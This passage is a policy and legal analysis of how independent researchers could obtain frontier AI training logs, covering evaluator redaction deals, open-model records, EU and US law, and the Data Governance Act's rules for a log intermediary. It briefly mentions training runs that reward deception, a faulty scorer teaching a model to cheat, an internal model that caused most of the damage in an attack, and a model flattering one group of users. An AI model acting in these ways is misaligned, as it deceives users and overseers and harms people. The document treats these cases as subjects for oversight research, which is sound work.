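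Developers and evaluators agree that some information must stay secret, but they have not settled how much control the developer should have over the evaluator's report. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors give the company time to fix problems before publication. Such delays are common practice for security flaws, but when an assessor finds that a training run rewarded deception, a delay protects the public only if the company uses it to repair or withdraw the model.

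Redaction is a harder problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

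Anthropic's power to redact did not prevent METR from disagreeing with it publicly. On the same day, METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), after reading a private version of that report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

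Publishing METR's conclusion is an improvement because it lets the public rely on METR instead of Anthropic, but readers still cannot check that conclusion. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it showed overall. A second opinion would be most useful in such a case, but other researchers cannot offer one on evidence they have not seen. An intermediary could help by giving a second team access to the same records without making them public.

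The OpenAI pilot has more specific rules. Apollo may have to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal. Under these terms, readers can at least see where information is missing.

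Transluce accepted a stricter rule, which forbids it to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The rule would have severely limited what could be published about the Hugging Face case, where an internal research model did most of the damage. The problem would arise even more often with training logs, because every model is internal while its developer is training it. If an intermediary's researchers could publish only about released models, the public would learn nothing from their work on a model until its release.

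### Training logs in the open

Some developers publish their records. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, releases the OLMo family of language models with their training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Olmo 3, released in November 2025, has versions with 7 and 32 billion weights. Ai2 published material from each stage of its training, so a researcher can trace a behaviour back through the checkpoints to the data that came before it.

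Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, publishes its research process, including failures, as well as the results. Its contributors propose each experiment publicly before running it, and anyone can watch the loss curves during training. When the loss kept spiking while training a model with 32 billion weights, the project documented the failed fixes as well as the design change that worked.

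Large companies have occasionally done something similar. In 2022 Meta released the logbook its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights. The notes run to more than 100 pages and describe crashes, unstable training and improvised repairs. Hardware failures alone caused at least 35 manual restarts in about two months. Frontier companies now keep such incident notes private, but Meta's release shows that publishing them need not be ruinous, at least for a model with little commercial value.

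Open records have the best access terms of any route. Anyone can read everything released, publish whatever they find and check other researchers' work. However, the models are much weaker than frontier models and were trained on different data and tasks. Researchers can use open logs to show that a faulty scorer teaches a model to cheat, for example, but not to determine whether a particular frontier company's scorer did so. An intermediary could still test its search tools and privacy filters on open logs before asking a company to trust it with anything secret.

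Frontier companies have commercial and security reasons not to follow this example. Anthropic, for instance, considers details of computing power and training commercially sensitive. A non-profit such as Ai2, by contrast, wants others to copy its methods.

Companies can release selected measurements rather than everything or nothing. Mowshowitz called it an "excellent sign" that OpenAI later published data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity is computed from the loss, so this data may be a small part of what a training log contains, and it doesn't show which behaviour the company rewarded.

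### Access by law

No law in force in the EU or California gives an independent researcher a right to a frontier developer's training logs. Several rules require or encourage disclosure to others, but the recipients vary widely.

| Route | Who decides | What they can see | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Technical documentation, other information needed to check compliance, and the model itself | The Commission, subject to confidentiality |
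| EU Code of Practice | The developer, using criteria it publishes | Mainly the model and its reasoning | The outside evaluator, sometimes after a delay |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | A national regulator | Platform data needed to study certain risks | The researcher, who must publish free of charge |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature sets what developers must report | Safety policies, summaries of risk assessments and some incident reports | The developer, and the state in anonymised form |
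| US voluntary review | The developer, then federal officials | A model close to release | Unclear, because the framework is secret |

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, those that can perform a wide range of tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

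Developers must keep technical documentation, including descriptions of their training methods, main design choices, data and computing power. The Commission can request this documentation under Article 91, along with any additional information it needs to check compliance. Its AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer. The formal request must include its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline.

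If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. A company that refuses a request or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

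The Act does not mention reward records or incident notes, but the Commission could plausibly demand them as "additional information" if it needed them to judge whether a company had assessed and reduced its risks. On that reading, the Commission's power to demand information is the strongest existing legal power over training logs, but independent researchers cannot use it. Article 78 requires the Commission and the experts working for it to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so an expert who read the logs could not freely publish what they contained.

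A few outside scientists have some influence through the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can alert the AI Office to systemic risks and ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work. The Commission appoints the panel and decides whether to act.

The Commission's powers may also not cover some of the most worrying models. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. OpenAI described the main model in the Hugging Face attack as a research model not intended for production. The Commission might therefore be unable to obtain its training records, unless they were relevant to the risks of a model that OpenAI sold in Europe.

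The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more helpful to outside evaluators. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, but Meta declined. For a model with systemic risk, signatories agree to have qualified external evaluators test it before release. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment, or if they search properly and find nobody qualified.

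After release, signatories must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, to its chains of thought, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. They publish the criteria for choosing among applicants. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as the company's disclosure policy, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

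These are better publication terms than most embedded evaluators have. The material is much narrower, though, because the Code's list covers the model and its outputs but not its training records. A contract between a developer and an intermediary could combine the Code's limit on delay with the kind of records METR expects to see at OpenAI. The Code allows such a contract but doesn't require one.

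### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act offers a better model of how researchers could apply for data. It covers very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can use it to study systemic risks to people in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors, and to examine whether the platforms' remedies work. The procedure for non-public data has operated since 29 October 2025:

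1. A researcher at a research organisation applies to the regulator of the country where the platform is established, or to the regulator at home, which makes an initial assessment and passes it on. The application must disclose the project's funding, show that the researcher is independent of commercial interests and explain why the data is necessary. It must also describe how the researcher will keep the data secure.
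2. The regulator where the platform is established, often Ireland's, has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a formal request.
3. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It may do so only if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must propose another way to meet the request.
4. The regulator decides on the platform's objection within 15 days.
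5. The platform provides the data by the means set out in the request, which may be a secure processing environment. The researcher must make the results public free of charge.

The platform cannot choose its researchers, and it cannot reject a project just by citing a trade secret. It has to suggest an alternative, and someone else decides whether that alternative is good enough. There is no equivalent step when AI companies invite researchers in.

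The procedure has had little time to produce research. If everyone used the full time allowed, an application filed on the first day would have finished the fourth step in about March 2026, before the researcher had analysed anything. The best-known enforcement result came in December 2025, when the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data already publicly accessible on the platform. A different part of Article 40 covers such data, so the fine shows that regulators will enforce the article but is little evidence of how well they handle disputes over secrets.

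Article 40 does not cover training logs, because it applies to platforms and search engines rather than to AI models as such. A chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine if it had enough users. Even then, researchers could request only data they needed to study the service's systemic risks in the EU. The detailed rules give examples such as platforms' recommendations and the results of tests on new features. A regulator might read these broadly enough to include a company's tests of a chatbot, but it would be much harder to include the rewards from a training run two years earlier.

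An intermediary could copy most of the Digital Services Act's procedure by contract, including the deadlines, the limited grounds for objection and the duty to publish, but it could not legally compel developers to take part. A developer that disliked an independent committee's ruling on its objections could stop donating logs, whereas a platform can escape the Act only by leaving the European market.

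### American laws and proposals

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety policies and to report on each new frontier model, including how far they involved outside evaluators, though it does not require them to involve any. The state also receives summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but must keep the unredacted version for five years.

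The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger this duty, because the definition centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk arising outside an evaluation. A report would not have helped outside researchers much, since the law exempts such reports from public-records requests and the state will publish only anonymised summaries.

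Federal review is voluntary and even less open. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes a framework that the White House presented to leading companies in August but does not plan to publish. Developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The submitted model reportedly has to be as close to launch as possible rather than an early checkpoint, so reviewers would see little of the training process. The framework also gives "trusted partners" early access, but their identities are not public.

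Developers can also choose which government to work with. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. On the same day, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an organisation that had reviewed the incidents at OpenAI. A company may have good reasons to prefer one evaluator, but an evaluator that can lose its access this way has a reason to please the company.

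The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor quoted by Nolan, argued that oversight belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The bill gives nobody access unless it becomes law, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

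Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in July that the heads of three leading AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release. Amodei preferred a federal agency, modelled on the US aviation regulator, that could block a release. Hassabis proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee. Altman wanted a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies.

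Amodei went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined legislation that would make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory for frontier developers, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. These are one chief executive's proposals and do not bind anyone, including Anthropic. If Congress adopted them, developers would have to admit some evaluators, but researchers who were not appointed as evaluators would still need another way to get access to the logs.

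## Registration and independence from companies

A non-profit that gives researchers access to training logs will be of little use if the companies that supply the logs control it. The European Union's Data Governance Act addresses this through registration. A national authority checks the organisation before it can use the official label, and supervises it afterwards. These rules should keep out a company's subsidiary, but they do very little about a company that provides most of an organisation's funding.

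### Getting onto the register

Article 18 sets five conditions. The organisation must:

- carry out data altruism activities
- be a legal person (a body, such as an association or foundation, that can sign contracts in its own name) with general-interest aims under national law
- be a non-profit, and remain "legally independent from any entity that operates on a for-profit basis"
- keep its data altruism work functionally separate from anything else it does
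- comply with a rulebook on information, security and technical standards, within 18 months of the rulebook's entry into force

The last condition depends on the European Commission, which has to write the rulebook. The Spanish government's *Data Altruism Organisations* therefore asks applicants to show that they comply with the rulebook only if the Commission has adopted one.

An organisation that has no logs yet can probably meet the first condition with plans alone, because the application form includes a question about what data the organisation "intends to control or process". If an authority disagreed, the organisation could collect its first logs without registering and apply later.

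Only a legal person can register as a data altruism organisation. Antoine, in *The Data Governance Act*, a legal commentary, points out that this requirement excludes the projects and studies through which most scientific research takes place. A group of university researchers could not register their project, so they would have to set up an association or foundation, or persuade their university to apply.

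Under Article 19 of the DGA, the organisation applies for registration in the member state where it has its main establishment. It supplies its statutes, contact details, general-interest objectives, sources of income and a description of the data it plans to handle. The public register does not show the sources of income, but the organisation must publish them on its own website and tell the authority about any change within 14 days. It does not have to disclose amounts, so a list of ten donors would not show whether one of them provides 80% of the money.

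If the organisation meets the conditions, the authority must register it within 12 weeks of receiving the application, and the registration is valid throughout the EU. According to the Austrian Business Service Portal's *Registration of a data altruism organisation in the Austrian register*, registration is free and the online form takes about 15 minutes. Austria also asks about the applicant's ownership structure. As Antoine notes, commercial intermediaries have to disclose this, but it is not on the DGA's list of required information for altruism organisations. The Czech regulator, CTU, states that it cannot yet register candidates.

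Opinions differ on how thorough the registration check is. The EU's data protection bodies, EDPB and EDPS (2021), found the procedure in the Commission's original proposal close to a mere declaration by the applicant. They worried that trust in the label would lead people to hand over personal data. Antoine, writing about the final law, considers the check substantive because the authority must conclude that an organisation meets Article 18 before registering it.

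The authority must decide whether an applicant meets the registration requirements, but it relies mainly on documents that the applicant provides. The statutes of a training-log intermediary would show who appoints its board, but not whether the intermediary had an informal understanding with a developer about which researchers to turn away.

### Records and the annual report

Article 20 requires a registered organisation to record everyone it has allowed to process its data, when they did so, the purpose they declared and any fees they paid. Each year it sends the authority a report on its activities, with a list of these users, the technical means they used, a summary of their results, and its own revenue and spending.

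For training logs, the summary of results could be a modest safeguard. Suppose a researcher finds that a training run rewarded deception, and a dispute with the developer delays the paper. The organisation would still have to summarise the result for the authority, so the authority would at least know the finding existed. But the DGA does not require anyone to publish the report.

The report also leaves out rejected applicants. An intermediary that rejected every critic of its largest donor could file an accurate list of the researchers it had accepted, and the authority would see nothing wrong. Transluce plans to go further than the DGA on this point by publishing what OpenAI refused to show it.

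A gap in the duties to record and list users could matter even more, because they cover only data that the organisation *holds*. An intermediary that stored copies of logs would clearly fall under these duties, but one that only supervised researchers on the developer's machines might argue that it held no data and had no users to record. An authority might reject that argument, since Article 21 has a rule for organisations that merely help others to process data, and the DGA therefore seems to cover them. It would be safer for the intermediary's own statutes to require the same records in both cases.

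### Organisations outside the EU

Several of the leading developers are American, and a training-log intermediary might well be too. An organisation with no establishment in the EU can register if it meets the same conditions as a European one and appoints a legal representative, a person or body that acts on its behalf, in a member state where it offers its services. It applies to that state's authority and comes under that state's jurisdiction. The authority, data subjects and data holders can deal with the representative as well as, or instead of, the organisation. The representative must show on request how the organisation complies, and anyone with a legal claim can still sue the organisation itself.

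An organisation that served only American researchers could not use this route, because it would not offer its services in any member state. The DGA does not define what counts as offering data altruism services. For commercial intermediaries, an accessible website is not enough under its preamble, but signs such as a mention of users in the EU can count. If authorities applied a similar test here, an American intermediary could probably qualify by inviting applications from European researchers.

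A Californian charity's legal form might cause more trouble. The Austrian Business Service Portal lists being a legal person under Austrian law as a condition, which the charity cannot literally meet, but it also describes how organisations without any EU establishment can register. Austria presumably accepts equivalent legal forms, since the route for foreign organisations would otherwise be nearly useless, but a careful applicant would ask first.

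A foreign organisation's representative gives the authority a contact, but the logs, computers and directors may all be in California. Legislators evidently saw this problem, because Article 35 required the Commission to examine how far penalties against such organisations can be enforced. The authority can suspend a foreign commercial intermediary's service if its representative fails to provide the necessary information, but Article 24 gives the authority no equivalent power over altruism organisations.

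### Supervision and penalties

The supervising authority must be independent of the organisations it registers. It can start an inquiry on its own initiative or on request, and any person or company can lodge a complaint. If it finds a breach, it notifies the organisation, which has 30 days to respond. It can also order the breach to stop. An organisation that still does not comply loses the label and its place on the register, and the authority must announce that it has withdrawn the label. The organisation can challenge the authority's binding decisions in court.

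A law firm's commentary, CMS's *The DGA is expected to spur on data altruism*, says that the authority may impose sanctions, but Article 24 names only the loss of the label and removal from the register. Article 34 leaves other penalties to the member states, which must make them "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and consider factors such as the gravity of the breach and any financial gain from it. The DGA sets no amounts, so an organisation that could choose where to register might prefer a lenient country.

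The EDPB and EDPS criticised the proposal for giving authorities little more than a power to request information, which they thought inadequate for a label that would raise high expectations. The final text still has no express power to inspect an organisation's premises or systems, although it allows "appropriate and proportionate measures" to secure compliance. The EDPB and EDPS also wanted data protection authorities to be the main supervisors, but member states were free to choose other bodies. Austria's authority is part of the Federal Chancellery, and the Czech one regulates telecoms. Neither is obviously suited to judge whether an intermediary has handled reinforcement learning transcripts fairly.

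These sanctions would do little against the main danger for a training-log intermediary, which is pressure from the developers that fund it. They apply to the organisation and not to its donors, so a developer would not breach Articles 18 to 21 by threatening to stop its funding unless the intermediary dropped a project. A fine on the intermediary would mostly reduce the money available for research. Removal from the register would not close it down, because an organisation can practise data altruism without registering. If developers and researchers want registration to matter, their contracts could make it a condition of access to the logs.

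### Neutrality rules for commercial intermediaries

The DGA's best-known neutrality rules, in Article 12, govern data intermediation services and do not apply to data altruism organisations. Article 15 exempts non-profits that collect data for the general interest, unless they aim to run a marketplace. Calling a training-log intermediary "neutral under the DGA" would therefore be wrong, or at least would overstate what registration guarantees.

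| Matter | Data intermediation service | Recognised data altruism organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Must notify the authority, which does not first check compliance | May apply, and the authority checks compliance before registering it |
| Profit | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Separation | Must run the service through a separate legal person | Must be legally independent of for-profit entities and keep altruism work functionally separate |
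| Own use of the data | Generally limited to making it available to users | Allowed, for the general-interest objectives that the giver accepted |
| Access for users | Must be fair, transparent and non-discriminatory | No equivalent rule |
| Prices | Must not depend on whether the customer buys other services | No equivalent rule, but it must record fees and report revenue |
| Security of non-personal data | Appropriate, and the highest level for competitively sensitive information | Appropriate |
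| Insolvency | Must provide for continuity and let data holders retrieve stored data | No equivalent rule |
| Sanctions named in the DGA | Fines, suspension or closure of the service | Orders to stop a breach, loss of the label and removal from the register |

Antoine is right that the criteria for altruism organisations are "even stricter" than those for commercial intermediaries on what kind of body can register, but not on how that body must treat people who want the data. A marketplace may belong to a profit-making group, while an altruism organisation may not. However, a researcher whom an altruism organisation unfairly excludes has no rule on fair access to rely on when complaining, whereas a company unfairly excluded by a marketplace has the same right to complain and can cite a breach of Article 12.

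The exemption would normally cover a training-log intermediary, even if it charged researchers a fee towards its costs. Article 20 requires organisations to record the fees they receive, which clearly implies that some will charge them. Article 12 would probably apply if developers began selling access to their logs through the intermediary to any auditor willing to pay, because that would look like a marketplace. The intermediary would then have to grant access on fair terms and could no longer study the logs for its own purposes.

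The EDPB and EDPS doubted that an organisation could stay independent if it relied on fees from the people who use its data, because it would have an incentive to encourage more use. They thought non-profit status only partly solved this. An intermediary for training logs could have a similar incentive to approve more projects if researchers paid it fees, but if it relied on donations from developers, it could be reluctant to approve projects that might embarrass them.

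### The meaning of "legally independent"

The DGA does not define "legally independent". The Commission's proposal required data altruism organisations to be "independent" of for-profit entities, and the EDPB and EDPS asked for clarification on whether this meant legal, organisational or economic independence. The final text adds only the word "legally", the narrowest of the three meanings.

The independence condition must mean more than being a separate legal person. Article 18 already requires every organisation to be a legal person, and courts usually avoid readings that make a condition redundant. Independence most naturally means that no for-profit entity has a legal right to direct the organisation, whether through ownership, votes or the power to appoint its board.

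Other parts of the DGA support this reading. Under Article 2, whether a body belongs to the public sector depends partly on whether the state provides most of its money or appoints more than half of its board. Under the definition of a public undertaking, public bodies are presumed to have a "dominant influence" if they hold most of the capital, control most of the votes or can appoint more than half of the board. Legislators therefore had tests for funding and control available, but included neither in Article 18. An authority could reasonably use the control test to interpret "legally independent", but using the funding test would be much harder to justify, since funding a body is not a legal power over it.

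Antoine's reading of the registration conditions as aimed at guaranteeing neutrality counts against the narrower reading, since an organisation that one company finances is hardly neutral towards that company. Applicants also have to provide information about their income, which might suggest that income affects the decision. But the purpose could simply be to make that information public so that others can judge for themselves. The narrower reading still seems better, although no court ruling or official guidance cited in the commentary confirms it.

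### Hard cases

A developer could probably set up the intermediary, since Article 18 does not address who founds an organisation. A foundation with its own board and no owner would be legally independent of the company that endowed it, but a non-profit company whose only shareholder is the developer would not be. A founder with no ownership stake could still keep legal control if the organisation's statutes let it replace directors, change the organisation's purposes or dissolve it. An authority that read those statutes closely should refuse to register the organisation.

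*Donating most of the budget* is very likely compatible with registration. The organisation would have to name the developer among its sources of income, but the DGA doesn't limit how much of that income can come from one source. An intermediary that gets 80% of its budget from one developer could therefore be legally independent of it but not financially independent, because it plainly could not carry on without that money. Article 18 may even increase this dependence. Antoine points out that a non-profit cut off from for-profit entities needs money from somewhere, and that functional separation requires costly infrastructure. A body that needs secure computers and expert staff will be tempted to accept whatever the developers offer.

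A developer with one seat on a board of seven would not control the organisation. Four seats would give it control, and the organisation should then fail the independence requirement. A right to veto decisions is harder to classify, because it lets a company block projects but not direct them. Even a single seat without a veto could do harm, because the director might learn which researchers were investigating the company and what they had found, or see material from a competitor's logs. Competition law, which the DGA leaves in force, restricts the exchange of sensitive information between rivals but does not bar the director from the board.

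*Seconded staff*, employees whom a developer lends to the intermediary but continues to pay, would probably not affect registration either. They might be very useful, since few outsiders know how a company's logs work, but they would also have a reason to please the developer. Article 26 bars the supervising authority's senior managers and responsible staff from activities that may conflict with their independence of judgement. The DGA contains no such rule for the staff of the organisations that the authority supervises.

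The text is least clear about foundations that control an AI company. The best known is the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that controls the company OpenAI, though no published source shows that it has sought registration. Such a foundation could argue that, read literally, Article 18 requires only that it be "legally independent" of the company, and that it meets this condition because the company has no legal control over it. But a foundation whose wealth consists largely of shares in an AI developer has a strong interest in that developer's reputation. If the purpose of the condition is neutrality, as Antoine argues, an authority should refuse registration. Either decision would be defensible, and a court might have to settle the matter.

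*An existing non-profit evaluator*, such as METR, could show its independence much more easily, provided no company had rights over it. Its difficulty would be functional separation, which the DGA does not define. The Commission first wanted altruism work done in a legally separate structure, but the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the governments' compromise draft of May 2021, replaced this with functional separation. An evaluator could therefore run the log archive as a department, presumably with its own staff, systems and accounts, without creating a second organisation.

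That would satisfy the DGA but leave two conflicts of interest. The evaluator would decide whether other researchers could study logs it was also studying, including researchers who wanted to check its conclusions. It would still depend on developers' goodwill for its other work, a pressure METR acknowledged in its report on OpenAI.

### Extra clauses for a training-log intermediary

The DGA's rules would prohibit an intermediary from using donated logs to build a commercial product, passing them to a rival for product development, or being a developer's subsidiary. It is more likely that an intermediary would obstruct research to protect its funding. For example, a researcher might apply to study whether a large donor's scoring program rewarded deception. The intermediary's director, concerned about next year's grant, might ask for a narrower proposal and then another revision, until the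 researcher gives up. This would not clearly breach the DGA, so the intermediary would need stricter rules of its own.

The intermediary's statutes could reserve every voting seat on the board for people who do not work for a frontier developer, own shares in one or hold a promise of future employment there. Recent employees would have to wait two or three years before taking a voting seat. Developers could advise on security and on how to read the logs through a committee with no vote on projects or publications. The DGA's preamble recommends ethics councils or boards that include representatives of civil society, and such a council could hear appeals from researchers the intermediary had refused.

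The intermediary needs two funding caps, one on each company's share of its budget and one on the industry's total share. If no company may provide more than a fraction *c* of the budget, the intermediary needs at least 1/*c* donors, so a cap of 20% means at least five. But five developers giving 20% each would still supply the whole budget, and all five might prefer that researchers avoid certain subjects. With an industry cap of 50%, the intermediary could lose every developer's donation and still have at least half its income. Both caps would have to count donated computing power and seconded staff at their market value, or a company could avoid them by giving in kind.

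Conflict-of-interest rules would bar anyone with a recent financial or professional tie to a developer from choosing projects about that developer or its direct competitors, and from checking the results. Seconded employees could explain file formats and fix software but would not see applications or unpublished findings. If an evaluator ran the archive, outsiders would have to decide on requests to re-examine the evaluator's own work.

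The intermediary could take several other clauses almost directly from Article 12. It could promise researchers fair, transparent and non-discriminatory access, give logs the highest level of security, and arrange for another body to take over if it became insolvent. It could also publish its annual report, adding how many applications it had refused, why, and how many of the refusals concerned each donor. Applicants' names could stay confidential.

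Such clauses need a means of enforcement. The statutes form part of the application for registration, so the intermediary would have to notify the authority of any change to them within 14 days. The authority could object to a change that gave a developer legal control, but probably not to one that raised the intermediary's funding cap from 20% to 60%, because the DGA sets no cap. Where national law allows, the founders could require an outside body's consent to amend these clauses. Researchers could also have a contractual right to take a refusal to arbitration.

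## Permission, consent and limits on purpose

Donating the non-personal parts of training logs requires only the developer's permission, but donating any personal data in them requires consent or some other ground in privacy law. Many logs contain both kinds of data, including the reinforcement learning transcripts that would be most useful after an incident.

Recital 46 of the European Union's Data Governance Act allows a holder of non-personal data to permit processing "for a range of purposes not established at the moment of giving the permission". A developer could donate its loss curves for safety research in general, and a researcher could later use them to test an idea that nobody had at the time of the donation.

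The DGA gives no such freedom with personal data. Under Article 1(3), the law creates no legal basis for processing it, and EU privacy law prevails if the two conflict. A registered organisation therefore needs the same legal basis under the GDPR as an unregistered one. An intermediary established in the EU would need one even if everyone named in the logs lived in California, because the GDPR covers its processing of personal data regardless of where those people live.

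### Sorting the logs

How much a developer can donate by permission depends on what each record contains. The DGA does not mention training logs, so this is an inference from its definitions.

| Record | Personal data it may contain | What permission could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and gradient curves | None | Everything |
| Configuration files | Staff names in comments and file paths | Everything, once the developer strips out the names |
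| Automatic reward scores | None, if separated from the transcripts | Everything |
| Transcripts of machine-written tasks | Occasional real names that the model recalls | Nearly everything, after a check |
| Transcripts of tasks built from user conversations or public code | Whatever users typed, and programmers' names and email addresses | Little, until the developer anonymises them |
| Human ratings | Raters' identities, opinions and working hours | Averages over many raters |
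| Pretraining text | Anyone named on a scraped page | The proportion from each source, but not the text |
| Checkpoints | Whatever the model memorised | Unclear, because a model can sometimes repeat personal details from its training |
| Incident notes | The names and conduct of staff | Edited summaries |

Transcripts can contain personal data even when no user took part in the training, because AI developers often build programming tasks from public code, which can carry its authors' names. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, gives a similar example in its consultation draft, *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). An institute studies the history of an open-source program, and the names of the program's developers are personal data.

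The GDPR still applies to a log that contains personal data, even if most of the log is machine-written. The DGA leaves privacy law in force even where personal and non-personal data are "inextricably linked". Filtering out personal data helps but may not be enough. If 2% of a million transcripts contain details of a real person, a filter that catches 99% of them still misses 200.

Developers could instead sort transcripts by where the task came from. A developer should know which tasks it built from user conversations or public code, so it could hold back those transcripts and give permission for the rest. This is much more reliable than searching for names, although researchers would lose the tasks that most resemble real use.

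Even when privacy is not a concern, a developer may lack the legal right to share logs that contain copyrighted text or tasks it bought from a supplier under a confidentiality agreement. Before accepting the logs, an intermediary should ask the developer to confirm that it has the right to share each group of tasks.

### Asking users and raters

The DGA usually relies on consent for personal data. Chatbot users could agree to let researchers study their conversations and any training transcripts built from them. The EDPB accepts "broad consent", in which people agree to an area of research before anyone has planned the individual projects. Scientific research in general is too vague an area, but cancer research is specific enough. "Research into how AI models learn to deceive" would probably also be specific enough, but "improving AI" probably would not.

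Broad consent needs extra safeguards to make up for its lack of detail. The EDPB suggests a web page that describes each project as it develops, a newsletter, a time limit, and an oversight body that could include a representative of the participants. It also mentions an independent data trustee, a neutral intermediary between those who hold data and those who use it. A training-log intermediary would have much the same role.

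In one of the EDPB's examples, a network of university hospitals asks patients to let researchers use their treatment records in several areas of medicine. The hospitals collect new data under that consent for five years, and then ask again if the patient returns. An independent ethics committee approves every project. A chatbot company could copy most of this, and could also seek "dynamic consent", asking people about each new project as it arises. It already has a way to reach its users, which many researchers lack.

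Consent would still leave large gaps. A user who discusses a colleague's illness cannot consent for the colleague. Users who agree may also differ from those who refuse, so researchers studying the donated conversations could misjudge how often a problem occurs. The company also cannot make consent to research a condition of using the chatbot unless the research is necessary for the service, which it rarely would be.

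For raters, the problem is that consent must be freely given. The EDPB advises organisations not to rely on consent if an imbalance of power leaves any doubt about whether it is free. It does not discuss raters, but people who depend on a developer for their next batch of work might reasonably feel unable to refuse. Consent is unworkable for scraped text because nobody could contact everyone named in it.

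Ruohonen and Mickelsson object more generally that people often do not understand what they are agreeing to online, and that data altruism needs flexibility that the GDPR's consent rules may not allow. Broad consent partly addresses the need for flexibility, but it does little to help people understand what they are agreeing to, since few chatbot users know what a reinforcement learning transcript is or that their words might be in one.

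Article 25 of the DGA provides for a common European form to collect both consent and permission, with modules for different sectors and purposes. The pending reform would probably abolish this form, so an intermediary should plan to write its own.

### Anonymising the transcripts

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a developer could anonymise a transcript and then donate it by permission. Deleting names is not enough to anonymise it, because a user who mentions a rare disease, a small town and an unusual job may still be easy to identify. Ruohonen and Mickelsson warned in 2023 that machine learning would probably make re-identification more efficient, and language models have since become far better at such inferences.

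Developers do not yet have settled guidance on how much anonymisation is enough. In April 2026 the EDPB (2026) created a team to speed up work on its unfinished guidelines.

Removing details from logs can also remove the evidence researchers need. One model in AuditBench, the auditing experiment described earlier, gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Software that blanked out every employer's name would have hidden this pattern. A better tool would replace each employer's name with a consistent code, so researchers could see that the model treated one group differently and ask the intermediary what the group had in common.

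Under the GDPR, consistent codes are a form of pseudonymisation, not anonymisation, so the data remains personal for anyone who has the key or another reasonable way to identify people. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, October 2026) reports that the governments want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. In a June draft, the Council of the EU paid particular attention to organisations that pass such data to someone who can identify the people in it. An intermediary should therefore assume that coded transcripts are still personal data, at least while it holds the key.

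### Other grounds in the GDPR

An organisation can sometimes process personal data without consent. The most promising legal ground for training logs is "legitimate interests", which requires the organisation to weigh its reasons for using the data against the interests of the people concerned. The EDPB says that genuine scientific research often deserves significant weight, whether or not the researcher seeks a profit.

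The GDPR also presumes that research is compatible with the purpose for which the data was first collected. A developer that collected conversations to run a chatbot can therefore pass them to an intermediary for research without testing whether the two purposes are compatible. Both organisations still need a legal ground. If the developer originally relied on consent for a narrower purpose, it would have to ask for new consent or find another ground.

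The balance depends partly on what users would expect. Someone who read that a company might train models on their chats would not necessarily expect strangers to read them. The intermediary would have a much better case if it replaced names with codes, kept the transcripts in a secure environment and let people object. It could still refuse an objection if the research were necessary for a task in the public interest, but it would have to consider the person's particular situation.

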